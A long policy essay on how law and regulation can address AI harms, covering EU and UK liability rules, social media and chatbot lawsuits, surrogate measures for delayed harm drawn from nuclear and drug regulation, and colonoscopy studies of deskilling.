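The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) imposes joint and several liability for defective products, including software, that companies first put on the market from 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. She can sue the manufacturer and the maker of any component that caused the defect. A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, also counts as a manufacturer. This could make both the developer of an AI model and the firm that built a product on it liable for the same injury.

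The directive also makes proof easier. A court must presume that a product was defective if the company withholds relevant evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned. Once a defect is established, the court must presume causation if the damage is of a kind "typically consistent with the defect in question". Where technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that the defect, or the causal link, is likely. For example, according to the directive's introductory recitals, a claimant in a case about an AI system need not explain how the system works or how its workings make causation hard to prove. The company may rebut any of these presumptions.

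If there is a 23% chance that the app caused a user's depression, she would still struggle to win her claim. She must first prove that the app is defective, meaning that it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect, and three extra cases per 1,000 users may not be enough. If she succeeds, perhaps because the app broke a safety rule written to protect mental health, the court might presume that the defect caused her depression. The company could then produce the study showing that 77% of depressed users would have been depressed anyway, even though that study is also the best evidence that the app harms users as a group. The presumptions should help far more where an injury is obvious but the fault inside the machine is hard to identify, as when a robot strikes someone for no apparent reason.

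National courts may differ in how much they help claimants. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's late-summer survey, found that draft laws in Finland and Sweden use less demanding language for "excessive difficulties", which may conflict with the directive. At that point, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into national law, and five countries had made no known public progress.

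The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological injury), damage to property that is not purely for professional use, and the loss of private data. Pure economic loss, privacy violations and discrimination are not enough for a claim on their own, although other laws may cover them. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses their AI agents cause, and the directive would not help them recover the money. It also would not help a radiologist who can no longer read a scan unaided, because a lost skill is not legally an injury. Claims generally expire ten years after the product reaches the market, or 25 years if the injury is slow to emerge.

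In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts presume causation under certain conditions and order AI providers to disclose evidence, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced work programme including withdrawal of Artificial Intelligence liability directive*. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would drop the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it published the formal notice that October, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

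The withdrawal probably matters less for diffuse harm than for other kinds. The proposed presumption would have linked a company's fault to its AI system's output, but the claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage, which the app user cannot do. A job applicant rejected by a badly tested system would have gained more. In October 2026, members of the European Parliament argued over reviving the law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialists and Greens want AI companies to answer for harm as other manufacturers do, while Arba Kokalari, a leading centre-right member, considers the AI Act sufficient.

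### The UK statement on AI harms

England has no equivalent legislation, and the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks none is needed. The Taskforce is an influential, industry-led group of lawyers that clarifies how English law applies to new technology. It published a legal statement on AI harms in July 2026. The statement does not bind judges, but Mills & Reeve expects it to influence them (*FutureProof*, 2026).

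The statement starts with the ordinary "but for" test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. The Taskforce accepts that AI systems are opaque but doesn't think this makes causation harder to prove than in other fields. Experts could vary the prompts and run the system again to learn why it produced a given answer. That is sensible for a wrong diagnosis or a refused loan, but it doesn't help the app user, because rerunning the app can't show how the user's year would have gone without it.

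If the "but for" test fails, the Taskforce sees no reason why courts could not use *Fairchild*, or a separate doctrine called material contribution. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that this doctrine applies when several parties have each wrongfully contributed to a single harm, even though no one contribution was necessary or sufficient to cause it. It could suit a fault that spreads across several AI suppliers. But the claimant must still show, on the balance of probabilities, that a given firm's conduct contributed to her own injury, and 23% is again too low to meet that standard.

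The statement also affects which firm a claimant should sue. According to Whittaker's summary of it in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, the developer of a narrow application is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, while the developer of a general-purpose model usually won't be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. Whittaker belonged to the expert group that supported the drafting. In the earlier restaurant example, a customer with an allergy would probably do better to sue the restaurant, or whoever built its ordering tool, than the company that trained the model.

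The UK's 1987 strict liability law covers AI inside physical products but probably not pure software, and the Law Commission intends to review this. Until the law changes, someone injured by a newly released chatbot could sue without proving fault in Budapest but probably not in London. Many people in British healthcare are less confident than the Taskforce. Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* reports that a call for evidence from the medicines regulator's commission on AI drew 761 responses, and that at least 77% of every group thought the liability framework was insufficient or had significant gaps. Respondents chose to take part, so the share among all clinicians and patients may be lower.

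### Social media and chatbot lawsuits

American juries have begun to decide whether social media harmed particular users. The plaintiff in the first trial, K.G.M., said that Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child and damaged her mental health. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent and that each company's negligence was a "substantial factor" in harming her (Huamani and Ortutay, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*).

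California's standard jury instructions define a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. A jury can decide this more easily than it can estimate what share of depressed teenagers would have been depressed without Instagram. The jurors did not have to put a number on the probability, and they could weigh her own history with the apps. Her position was therefore like that of the user with good medical notes, rather than the one with only a statistic.

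MLex reports that the jury split 10 to 2 after nine days of deliberation, one more than the nine votes California requires in a civil case. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, $2.1 million from Meta and $900,000 from YouTube, and the same amounts in punitive damages. It divided one injury between two suppliers 70 to 30 without a market-share formula or a separate RR for each product. Juries can evidently divide responsibility this way, but nobody can check whether this split was right.

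Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that the plaintiff's lawyers attacked the design of the apps rather than their content. The jury concluded that the companies had deliberately built addictive products and that executives knew it. This is strong evidence of fault but weaker evidence of causation, since a company can intend to hook its users without causing a particular user's illness, and jurors may not keep the two questions apart.

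Later events have not settled the law. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict*, 2026). The next trial would have tested the claims of two more teenagers, but TikTok, YouTube, Meta and Snap all settled with them on confidential terms (Bansal, *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial*, 2026). Snap settled last, on the Monday of the week opening statements were due. The settlements compensate the plaintiffs but leave no ruling on causation for the thousands of similar cases still waiting.

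Lawsuits over chatbots and suicide have more direct evidence, because there are records of the conversations. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died. A federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims to proceed in May 2025, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury had considered causation. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old sued in August 2025. OpenAI responded that he had misused ChatGPT, that he had been at risk long before he used it, and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

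When a chatbot user dies by suicide, a transcript can show what the chatbot wrote and how the user replied. A court still has to judge whether the user would have lived without the chatbot, and suicide usually has several causes. Traditionally, courts often treated suicide as an independent act that broke the chain of causation. Population figures would be especially hard to use here, because a chatbot may talk some people out of suicide while making others more likely to attempt it. If the two effects were equal, the relative risk would be 1 and the probability of causation calculated from it would be zero, even for families whose children would still be alive without the chatbot.

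### Harms with no individual plaintiff

All these cases start with someone who is ill or has died. Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar at KU Leuven in Belgium, argued in *Beyond the individual* (2021) that AI law concentrates too heavily on such people. In her terms, individual harm damages one person's interests. Collective harm damages the interests of a group and is the sum of the harms to its members. Societal harm damages an interest that everyone shares and goes beyond the sum of the harms to individuals. The refusal of one loan because of a biased model is an individual harm, and the 3,000 extra cases of depression are a collective one. A loss of public confidence that elections or courts are fair would be a societal harm, even for citizens whom no AI system had misjudged.

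A public authority can sometimes sue over collective harm without naming any victims. British Columbia passed a law in 2000 that lets the province recover the cost of treating smokers from tobacco companies. The province can rely on statistics without proving what made any particular patient ill, and the court divides liability among the companies by market share. In 2025 a Canadian court approved a settlement of C$32.5 billion that covered this and similar claims. A similar law for the app would let a health service claim the cost of treating 3,000 people. It would work only for harms that appear in somebody's budget. British Columbia also had decades of research on smoking to draw on.

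A state can also sue without proving who was hurt. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) mentions a separate $375 million verdict against Meta in New Mexico, in a case brought by the state's attorney general. New Mexico's consumer protection law allows a penalty of up to $5,000 for each wilful violation, so the state can count deceptive acts rather than injured children. The number of violations is easier to establish than the number of injuries, but it may be a poor measure of how much harm the company did.

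Harm to society as a whole rarely has a claimant, even a public one. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a "liar's dividend", in which the spread of convincing fakes makes it easier to dismiss authentic recordings as false. A politician who escapes a real scandal this way has damaged the public's ability to hold him to account. Voters may never know it happened, and the companies whose image generators made fakes common had no part in his lie. US federal courts would normally dismiss a suit by a voter who did find out, because they do not hear complaints about an injury that every citizen shares equally.

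Smuha's answer comes from environmental law, where people can often demand information, take part in decisions and go to court without proving that they were personally injured. She proposes compulsory impact assessments that are open to public comment, independent monitoring, and similar procedural rights for citizens affected by AI. A citizens' group could then win a lawsuit against a company that failed to assess its product's effect on elections, without showing that the product had changed any votes.

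## Measuring harm that takes years to appear

A citizens' group can sue over a missing assessment immediately, but an outcome-based rule can't be enforced until the outcome occurs. For some AI harms that could take ten years. In the meantime the technology spreads, firms change, legal deadlines pass, and it becomes hard to find people who never used the product for comparison.

### What the delay costs

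David Collingridge, a British academic, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government could change it easily but doesn't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people have built their work and institutions around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Oil companies began selling leaded petrol in the 1920s, for example, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped in 2021. AI could become entrenched in a similar way. If a hospital trains fewer radiologists because software reads most of its scans, it would need about a decade to train replacements.

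The dilemma has exceptions. Rich countries phased out most ozone-destroying chemicals about two decades after the first scientific warnings, even though refrigerators and air conditioners depended on them, because manufacturers found substitutes. Collingridge himself recommended favoring decisions that are easy to reverse. The legal scholar Noam Kolt wants regulators to try several different strategies at once and to give more weight to worst cases, because conventional risk analysis encourages policymakers to dismiss risks they can't easily quantify. Both approaches let a government act before the evidence is complete, but they will sometimes restrict a product that would have turned out to be harmless.

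Delay also shrinks the penalty. In the earlier worked example, discounting alone cut a $10 million bill due in ten years to about $4.6 million. If the firm also has a 10% chance each year of going out of business, it has only a 35% chance of surviving to pay, and the expected bill falls to about $1.6 million. The $1 million precaution then saves the firm only about $0.24 million. Even if the firm survives, the managers who approved the model may have left.

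Limitation periods, the legal deadlines for bringing a case, can rule out a penalty. In *Gabelli v. SEC* (2013), the US Supreme Court held that the five-year limit on federal civil penalties for fraud starts when the fraud is complete, even if the agency discovers it much later. A legislature could avoid this by defining the violation as the harm itself, so that the period starts only when the harm occurs. That would be hard to apply to gradual harm, such as a skill that fades over eight years, because there is no obvious date on which the loss occurred.

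The comparison group shrinks at the same time. Suppose a regulator arranges for an AI tool to reach a random half of a profession first, and the tool lowers unaided test scores by 10 points. If 60% of the other half start using the tool anyway, the gap between the two halves falls to 4 points. Detecting a 4-point gap would take about six times as many people as detecting a 10-point gap.

### Predicting a late outcome from early measures

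Medical researchers have long dealt with slow outcomes by measuring something that changes sooner, called a surrogate. A cancer trial might record whether tumours shrink, because waiting to see who dies could take years.

Ross Prentice, a biostatistician, gave the standard test for a surrogate in 1989. Once we know a person's surrogate measurement, learning whether the person received the treatment should tell us nothing more about the late outcome. If two patients' tumours have shrunk equally, and one of them took the drug, both should have the same life expectancy. In symbols,

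W ⊥ Y | S

where W is the treatment, Y is the late outcome, S is the surrogate, and ⊥ means "is independent of". In practice researchers also adjust for characteristics that people had beforehand, such as age.

A single surrogate rarely passes this test, because most treatments work in more than one way. Smaller school classes might raise adult earnings partly through better maths and partly through better social skills, and a maths score captures only the first. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines several early measures into one prediction. The method needs an experiment that records who received the treatment and how their early measures changed, but ends before the late outcome arrives. It also needs an older dataset that follows people from the early measures to the late outcome, which need not record who was treated.

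The researcher first uses the older records to estimate the average late outcome for people with each combination of early measures:

m(s) = E[Y | S = s]

This prediction is the surrogate index. The researcher then calculates it for everyone in the experiment and compares the groups:

estimated long-term effect = average m(S) with the treatment − average m(S) without it

If the relationships are linear, the researcher multiplies the treatment's effect on each early measure by the change in the late outcome predicted by a one-unit change in that measure, then adds the results.

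The estimate is correct under three assumptions. First, the groups in the experiment must not differ systematically except in treatment, which random assignment ensures. Second, the early measures must meet Prentice's condition, meaning the treatment can affect the late outcome only through them. Third, the link between the early measures and the late outcome must be the same in the older records as in the experiment, which Athey and colleagues call comparability. They prove that the two sets of data can't be used to test whether all three assumptions hold together. Testing that requires observing the treatment and the late outcome in the same people.

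The link between the early measures and the late outcome must also be causal. Ambitious trainees may practise more and also do better later for reasons other than the practice. If so, a tool that makes everyone practise more will help less than predicted from the older records. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows how such a hidden common cause can lead to a "surrogate paradox", in which a change improves the early measure but worsens the late outcome.

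### Two worked examples

Suppose a regulator wants to know how an AI assistant affects trainee accountants' ability to work without it five years later. Older records cover trainees from before the assistant existed. They show that each extra point on an unaided test after six months goes with 0.8 points on the five-year test, and each extra weekly hour of unaided practice goes with 2 points. A six-month experiment finds that the assistant lowers the early test score by 5 points and practice by 1.5 hours. The predicted effect is

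0.8 × (−5) + 2 × (−1.5) = −7 points.

If the assistant affects ability only through early learning and practice, the five-year test will also show a loss of 7 points, and the regulator will have known about the loss four and a half years earlier.

A rival product explains its answers well. It raises the six-month score by 5 points and leaves practice unchanged, so the predicted effect is 0.8 × 5 = +4 points. But trainees who use it also stop taking difficult cases to senior colleagues, which lowers their scores by 9 points over five years. Neither early measure covers this change in behavior. The true effect is 4 − 9 = −5 points, so the regulator has approved a harmful product based on a good experiment.

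The regulator could have caught the error by following both groups for five years or, if anyone had thought of it, by measuring how often trainees consulted their colleagues. A larger experiment would only have estimated the +4 more precisely.

Comparing people in past records with people today is a particular problem for AI. Records that link an early measure to an outcome ten years later must begin at least ten years ago, so the people in them learned without today's new AI systems. A good test score may have predicted lasting ability when students had to work everything out for themselves, but it may predict much less now that they can get help from AI.

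### How well the method has worked

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a Californian job-training programme from the 1980s. In Riverside, the programme had raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. The researchers set aside the later results and predicted the nine-year gain from Riverside's early data, using records from three other counties to link early employment, earnings and welfare payments to average employment over nine years. With three months of data, the method predicted a gain of 1.1 points. With 18 months, it predicted 6.1. If the researchers had assumed that the effect in the first 18 months would last, they would have predicted 11.7 points, nearly twice the actual gain.

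That is a good result for a case with detailed records and an outcome that resembles the early measures. It also depended on assuming Prentice's condition. Without that assumption, the same six quarters of data were compatible with any effect from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4. The researchers recommend building a library of surrogates that have matched real long-term results in several studies, so that later researchers don't have to take each one on trust.

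The method did less well in a test across more settings. Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, applied it to nine long-running randomised trials in poorer countries. It underestimated the benefits by 0.05 standard deviations on average. Bernard and colleagues suspect missing surrogates were part of the reason, and suggest treating such estimates as a lower bound on the true benefit. A regulator using the method might understate harms in the same way, but these trials can't test this because their effects were mostly positive.

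Technology companies face the same problem whenever they change a product, and their experience is the closest recent evidence on how surrogates might work for AI. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants thought that an effect seen in a short experiment rarely reverses later. In 95% of 200 experiments at Netflix, the results after two weeks would have led to the same decision as the results after two months.

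The exceptions matter more for harm, because many of them involve the quality of what people see. Facebook ranked posts for a random group of users without some of its usual quality signals, including those against clickbait. These users were more active than others on most measures after a month, but less active after two years. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had overtaken the comparison group's by three months. In both cases the early measure favoured the version that people used less later. Even the later results measured only use of the platform, which is what companies care about, and are weak evidence of whether users were better informed.

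Sigerson and colleagues mention that a similar problem may arise when a company adjusts a chatbot's model or standing instructions. They also identify a difficulty that would be severe for chatbots, which is that a permanent product change keeps affecting people after the early measurement, whereas a job-training course ends. The first week's data therefore can't capture the change's full effect. Because the product also keeps changing, a five-year study of a chatbot would measure the combined effect of every version released in that time. The workshop concluded that there is "no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment", even for checking a surrogate.

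### Core damage at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used a surrogate for delayed harm for decades. In 1986 it adopted a goal that nuclear plants should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of dying from cancer for people living nearby. About 2 in 1,000 Americans died of cancer each year, so the goal allows roughly 2 extra deaths a year per million neighbours. No one could check this by counting deaths, because the extra ones would occur decades after exposure and be indistinguishable from other cancer deaths.

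The 1986 policy set no numerical goal for damage to the reactor core, according to NRC (1997), a later staff paper. The agency added one afterwards. According to EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year stands in for delayed cancer deaths, and a limit of 1 in 100,000 on large early releases of radiation stands in for prompt deaths. If a core is damaged once in 10,000 years, neighbours stay within 2 deaths per million a year as long as fewer than 2% of them would die of cancer after such an accident. EPRI says the agency chose the figures to leave some margin.

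Core damage is too rare to count, so engineers calculate its frequency from events that are common enough to observe. Suppose a plant loses outside power once every 20 years, its backup generators fail in one of every 1,000 outages, and operators fail to restore power in time in half of those cases. This sequence would damage the core about once in 40,000 years (0.05 × 0.001 × 0.5 per year). The engineers add up the frequencies of all the sequences they can identify.

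Risk estimates are uncertain even for a well-studied machine. For the Surry nuclear plant in Virginia, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission calculated an average chance of core damage of 4 in 100,000 a year, with a 90% range from about 0.7 to 13 in 100,000. The agency's goal is 10 in 100,000, so Surry probably met it but might not have. Operating experience can't quickly show whether reactors meet the goal either, because if all of America's roughly 95 reactors were exactly at it, the country would expect one damaged core about every 105 years.

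The surrogate is usable because preventing core damage blocks the main path to harm. A reactor accident harms the neighbours mainly by damaging the core and releasing radiation from it. The surrogate does not cover every accident, since used fuel stored in a pool can release radiation while the core is intact. The cancer goal also limits only the risk to each neighbour, so it is no stricter for a plant near a city than for one in a desert. This is a serious omission if harm is spread over many people.

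Much of the measurable harm from the 2011 Fukushima disaster came from evacuating more than 100,000 people, which a goal based on cancer deaths does not count. In this case the surrogate, core damage, was a better measure than cancer deaths, because a plant that avoids core damage also avoids the evacuation. In June 2000, the NRC commissioners had rejected a staff proposal to make preventing core damage a safety goal in its own right.

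### Drugs approved on early evidence

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the best record in regulation for judging surrogates, because it requires companies to check them. Since 1992 its accelerated approval programme has allowed drugs for serious diseases onto the market if they improve a surrogate that is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". The company must then run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the trial fails or the company delays it.

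Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, followed every cancer use approved this way from 1992 to 2022:

| Position in August 2024 | Number of uses | Share of 166 |
|---|---|---|
| Converted to regular approval | 102 | 61% |
| Withdrawn | 30 | 18% |
| Still awaiting an outcome | 34 | 20% |

The median conversion took 3.1 years and the median withdrawal 3.8. Of the 132 uses with a final result, the FDA or the company withdrew nearly a quarter.

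Conversion to regular approval is weaker evidence of benefit than it sounds. For 84% of the 102 converted uses, the original evidence was the share of patients whose tumours shrank. Only 34 of the confirmatory trials showed that patients lived longer, and only 14 of the 35 that reported on quality of life found an improvement. The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR, 2024) publicised a smaller study of 46 drugs approved between 2013 and 2017, in which 63% won regular approval although only 43% had shown a clinical benefit. Trials can miss a real survival gain because patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug when their cancer worsens. Even so, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, describe the link between the usual cancer surrogates and survival as weak to moderate. They also report that more than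 half of accelerated approvals relied on a surrogate in the confirmatory trial as well, which can't show whether the surrogate reliably predicts a benefit to patients.

Naci and colleagues also estimated the effects of early access on patients in Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. About 179,000 of them received cancer drugs under accelerated approvals granted from 2012 to 2020. Some 17% took a drug for a use that later lost its approval, and 45% took one for a use that lengthened survival. Early access added about 76,000 years of life at an extra cost of $20.1 billion, and three approvals accounted for 68% of the gain. If a regulator had insisted on waiting, patients would have avoided a lot of useless treatment but lost those years of life.

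The FDA's power to withdraw drugs has worked slowly. The agency approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. Its confirmatory trial failed in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. In 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, because it cleared a protein called amyloid from the brain, when the agency had little experience with such drugs (Clinical Leader, a trade publication, 2026). The manufacturer abandoned Aduhelm in 2024 without completing the confirmatory trial.

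In December 2022, Congress strengthened the programme by letting the FDA require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before approval and by giving the agency a faster procedure for withdrawals. Tibau and colleagues found that conversion to regular approval took a median of 2.8 years when the trial had already started at approval and 5.6 years when it had not. Under the FDA's draft guidance *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024), a drug should not receive accelerated approval if a proper confirmatory trial would be infeasible. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) describes a newer draft in which the FDA prefers direct measures of patients' health "when feasible" and treats surrogates as an alternative.

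### Would surrogates work for AI harms?

The nuclear surrogate depends on a well-understood causal path, and the drug programme depends on later checks and the power to withdraw a product. Some AI harms meet these conditions better than others.

Lost skill comes closest to having a known causal path, because people who practise less generally get worse. Some professions also have measures that already predict later harm, such as how often a doctor finds precancerous growths during a colonoscopy. For damage to public reasoning, researchers would have to agree on the late outcome and then show that some early measure, such as belief in particular false claims, predicts it. A prevented attack has no late outcome, so researchers cannot validate a surrogate by waiting to see whether it predicted one.

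Checking for delayed effects on individual users is feasible. At least seven platforms have run experiments on a single feature for three months or more, and Facebook ran one on notifications for over a year. To detect a change of 0.05 standard deviations with 80% probability, a company would need about 6,300 people in each group. If 60% of the comparison group found a similar feature elsewhere, it would need about 39,000 in each group, a tiny share of a popular chatbot's users. But experiments on individuals can't capture effects on a whole society, since those effects also reach the comparison group, for example through the news. A regulator could compare whole schools or towns, but it would need many of them. Companies also tend to stop experiments early when the results look bad, as Sigerson and colleagues point out, so the long-run evidence covers beneficial changes better than harmful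 ones.

Withdrawal is the hardest condition to meet. The FDA withdraws a drug for a particular use, which protects future patients from it. A regulator could order a company to switch off a feature that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Switching a product off also does not restore skills that users lost or teach them skills they never learned, so an order based on a surrogate measure after six months does far more good than the same order based on proof of harm after ten years.

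A regulator could borrow from the drug programme by letting a company release an AI feature widely on good early measures, if a comparison group is already in place and the company commits to following it for several years. An inspector could check within weeks whether the group exists, and could fine the company promptly for abandoning the study. Any penalty for the harm itself would still come late, so until then the regulator would have to rely mainly on the threat of making the company withdraw the feature.

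## Loss of human skill

Lost skill is easier to study than most delayed harms, because a researcher can switch the tool off and test the person. Employers seldom have a reason to do this. A hospital counts what its doctors find with AI, a school marks homework that students wrote with a chatbot, and a software company tracks how much code its programmers release. All of these figures can rise while people's ability to work without AI falls.

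### How assisted results hide the loss

Besides depriving people of practice, a tool can change how they work while they still do the job. Troya and colleagues found in 2022 that doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when software marked suspicious growths on the screen.

Some skills fade faster than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports a test of 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots still read the instruments and handled the controls fairly well, although only two said they ever practised with all the automation off. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as tracking the plane's position without a map display or noticing a failed instrument after the experimenters had secretly disabled the warnings. A regulator who tested only their handling of the controls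 would have missed these problems. The pilots' minds wandered from the flight 20% of the time when the autopilot was flying and 7% of the time when they flew with no help. How often their minds wandered under automation was associated with their performance on the thinking tasks.

Some arithmetic shows why the loss stays out of sight. Suppose a doctor finds 70% of growths alone, the software finds 80%, and their misses are unrelated. Together they find

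1 − (0.3 × 0.2) = 94%.

If the doctor's own detection rate drops from 70% to 50%, the doctor and the AI together still find 1 − (0.5 × 0.2) = 90% of growths, down from 94%. The hospital could easily mistake that 4-point fall for a bad month, even though the number of missed growths has risen by two-thirds, from 6 in every 100 to 10.

### Two studies of colonoscopy

The best field evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancer. Hospitals already record how often each doctor finds at least one adenoma, so researchers can compare this adenoma detection rate before and after hospitals introduce AI.

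Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that adopted AI for colonoscopy. In the colonoscopies these doctors performed without AI, the adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% in the three months before adoption to 22.4% in the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, identified this study as the only direct evidence of deskilling that met its criteria. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI, and found no significant change after the AI was removed.

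| | Budzyń and colleagues (Poland) | Pedersen and colleagues (Norway) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000 past procedures) |
| Unaided procedures | 795 before AI, 648 after it arrived | 1,753 before AI, 1,521 after its removal |
| AI at the second measurement | Still in use on other patients | Gone |
| What counted as a find | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
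| Experienced doctors' rate | 28.4% to 22.4% | 28.3% to 27.2% |
| Odds ratio (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |

An odds ratio below 1 means that doctors found growths less often afterwards. The Norwegian interval for experienced doctors runs from 0.76 to 1.12, equivalent to their detection rate changing from 28.3% to between about 23% and 31%. The study therefore does not exclude a real loss of 5 percentage points. The Polish interval runs from a loss of 1.6 points to 10.5. A true loss of 2 to 5 points would fit both studies, although they counted different things.

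Another difference between the studies is that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using AI. If so, both results could be right, and a hospital could restore its doctors' skill by having them work without the software for a while. But the experienced Norwegian doctors had performed only about 180 procedures each with AI, so the study can't show whether skill would return after ten years of reliance.

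The choice of measure may also matter. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez reviews, AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%, mostly by finding adenomas smaller than 10 mm. If doctors who rely on AI stop noticing the smallest growths, counting only polyps of at least 5 mm would miss part of the loss. The Norwegian doctors also estimated polyp sizes by eye.

The Polish study's main weakness is that it had no comparison group. Sánchez lists seasonal variation, a change in the mix of patients and other trends over time as possible explanations for the fall. The study was also small. If the true loss was 3 points, a study of that size would usually reach statistical significance only when chance exaggerated the loss, so the measured loss of 6 points may be an overestimate.

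### Trainees

The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in 31.9% of procedures before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after its removal. The last figure is weak evidence that they kept some of the benefit, because the mix of doctors had changed. The three doctors with the lowest starting rates performed only 14, 17 and 25 procedures in the final phase, so the average gave more weight to doctors who had found more polyps from the start. If every doctor had kept their own starting rate, the group's final figure would have been 35.8%. The model that allows for differences between doctors gives an odds ratio of 1.03 (0.79–1.34), or almost no change from before AI.

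A result of no change is also ambiguous for trainees. These doctors' first-phase and last-phase procedures were about 17 months apart on average, and the doctors might have been expected to improve in that time. The right baseline is how good they would have become without AI, which nobody observed.

Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared three doctors who had trained with AI against three who had trained without it. In their first 1,000 unaided procedures each, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that the software's frequent alerts taught trainees to inspect the bowel more carefully. With 6,000 patients the difference is statistically significant, but the comparison is between only six doctors, who were not randomly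 assigned to their training. If doctors' rates typically vary by 6 points either side of the average, two groups of three will often differ by 5 points by chance.

A longer study by Okumura and colleagues also found that doctors maintained their unaided detection rates over three years. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the team acknowledges that its doctors performed procedures with and without AI throughout, which makes it hard to separate the software's direct effects from skills the doctors picked up by using it.

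### What lower detection means for cancer

When doctors detect fewer adenomas, their patients may later develop cancers that could have been prevented. Corley, Jensen and colleagues reported in 2014 that each extra percentage point in a doctor's adenoma detection rate was associated with a 3% lower risk that the doctor's patients would develop cancer before their next examination. If the relationship is causal, a 6-point fall raises that risk by about 20% (1/0.97⁶ ≈ 1.2).

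Doctors who detect more growths may also differ in other ways, such as how thoroughly they remove them. But Michal Kaminski and colleagues found in 2017 that cancer risk also fell among patients of doctors who had improved their own detection rates, which supports the view that better detection itself lowers the risk. The effect of deskilling could still be smaller than 20% if doctors mainly lose the ability to see tiny growths, which rarely become dangerous. The Okumura team agrees with its critics that nobody yet knows whether AI-supported detection prevents later cancers.

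If 8 patients in 10,000 develop such a cancer each year and deskilling raises that to 9.6, a regulator counting cancers directly would need to follow about 54,000 patients for ten years before AI and another 54,000 for ten years after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This is why detection rates serve as a surrogate for cancer, and decades of evidence support this surrogate.

### How many procedures it takes to notice

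Even the surrogate demands a lot of data. The number of procedures needed in each period is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² p(1 − p)/Δ²

where p is the detection rate, Δ is the change to be detected, 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real change. At a detection rate of 25%, the requirements are:

| Fall in detection | Unaided procedures needed per period | Time for one doctor (200 a year) | Time for a large hospital (3,000 a year) |
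|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | about 820 | 4 years | 3 months |
| 3 points | about 3,270 | 16 years | 13 months |
| 1 point | 29,400 | 147 years | 10 years |

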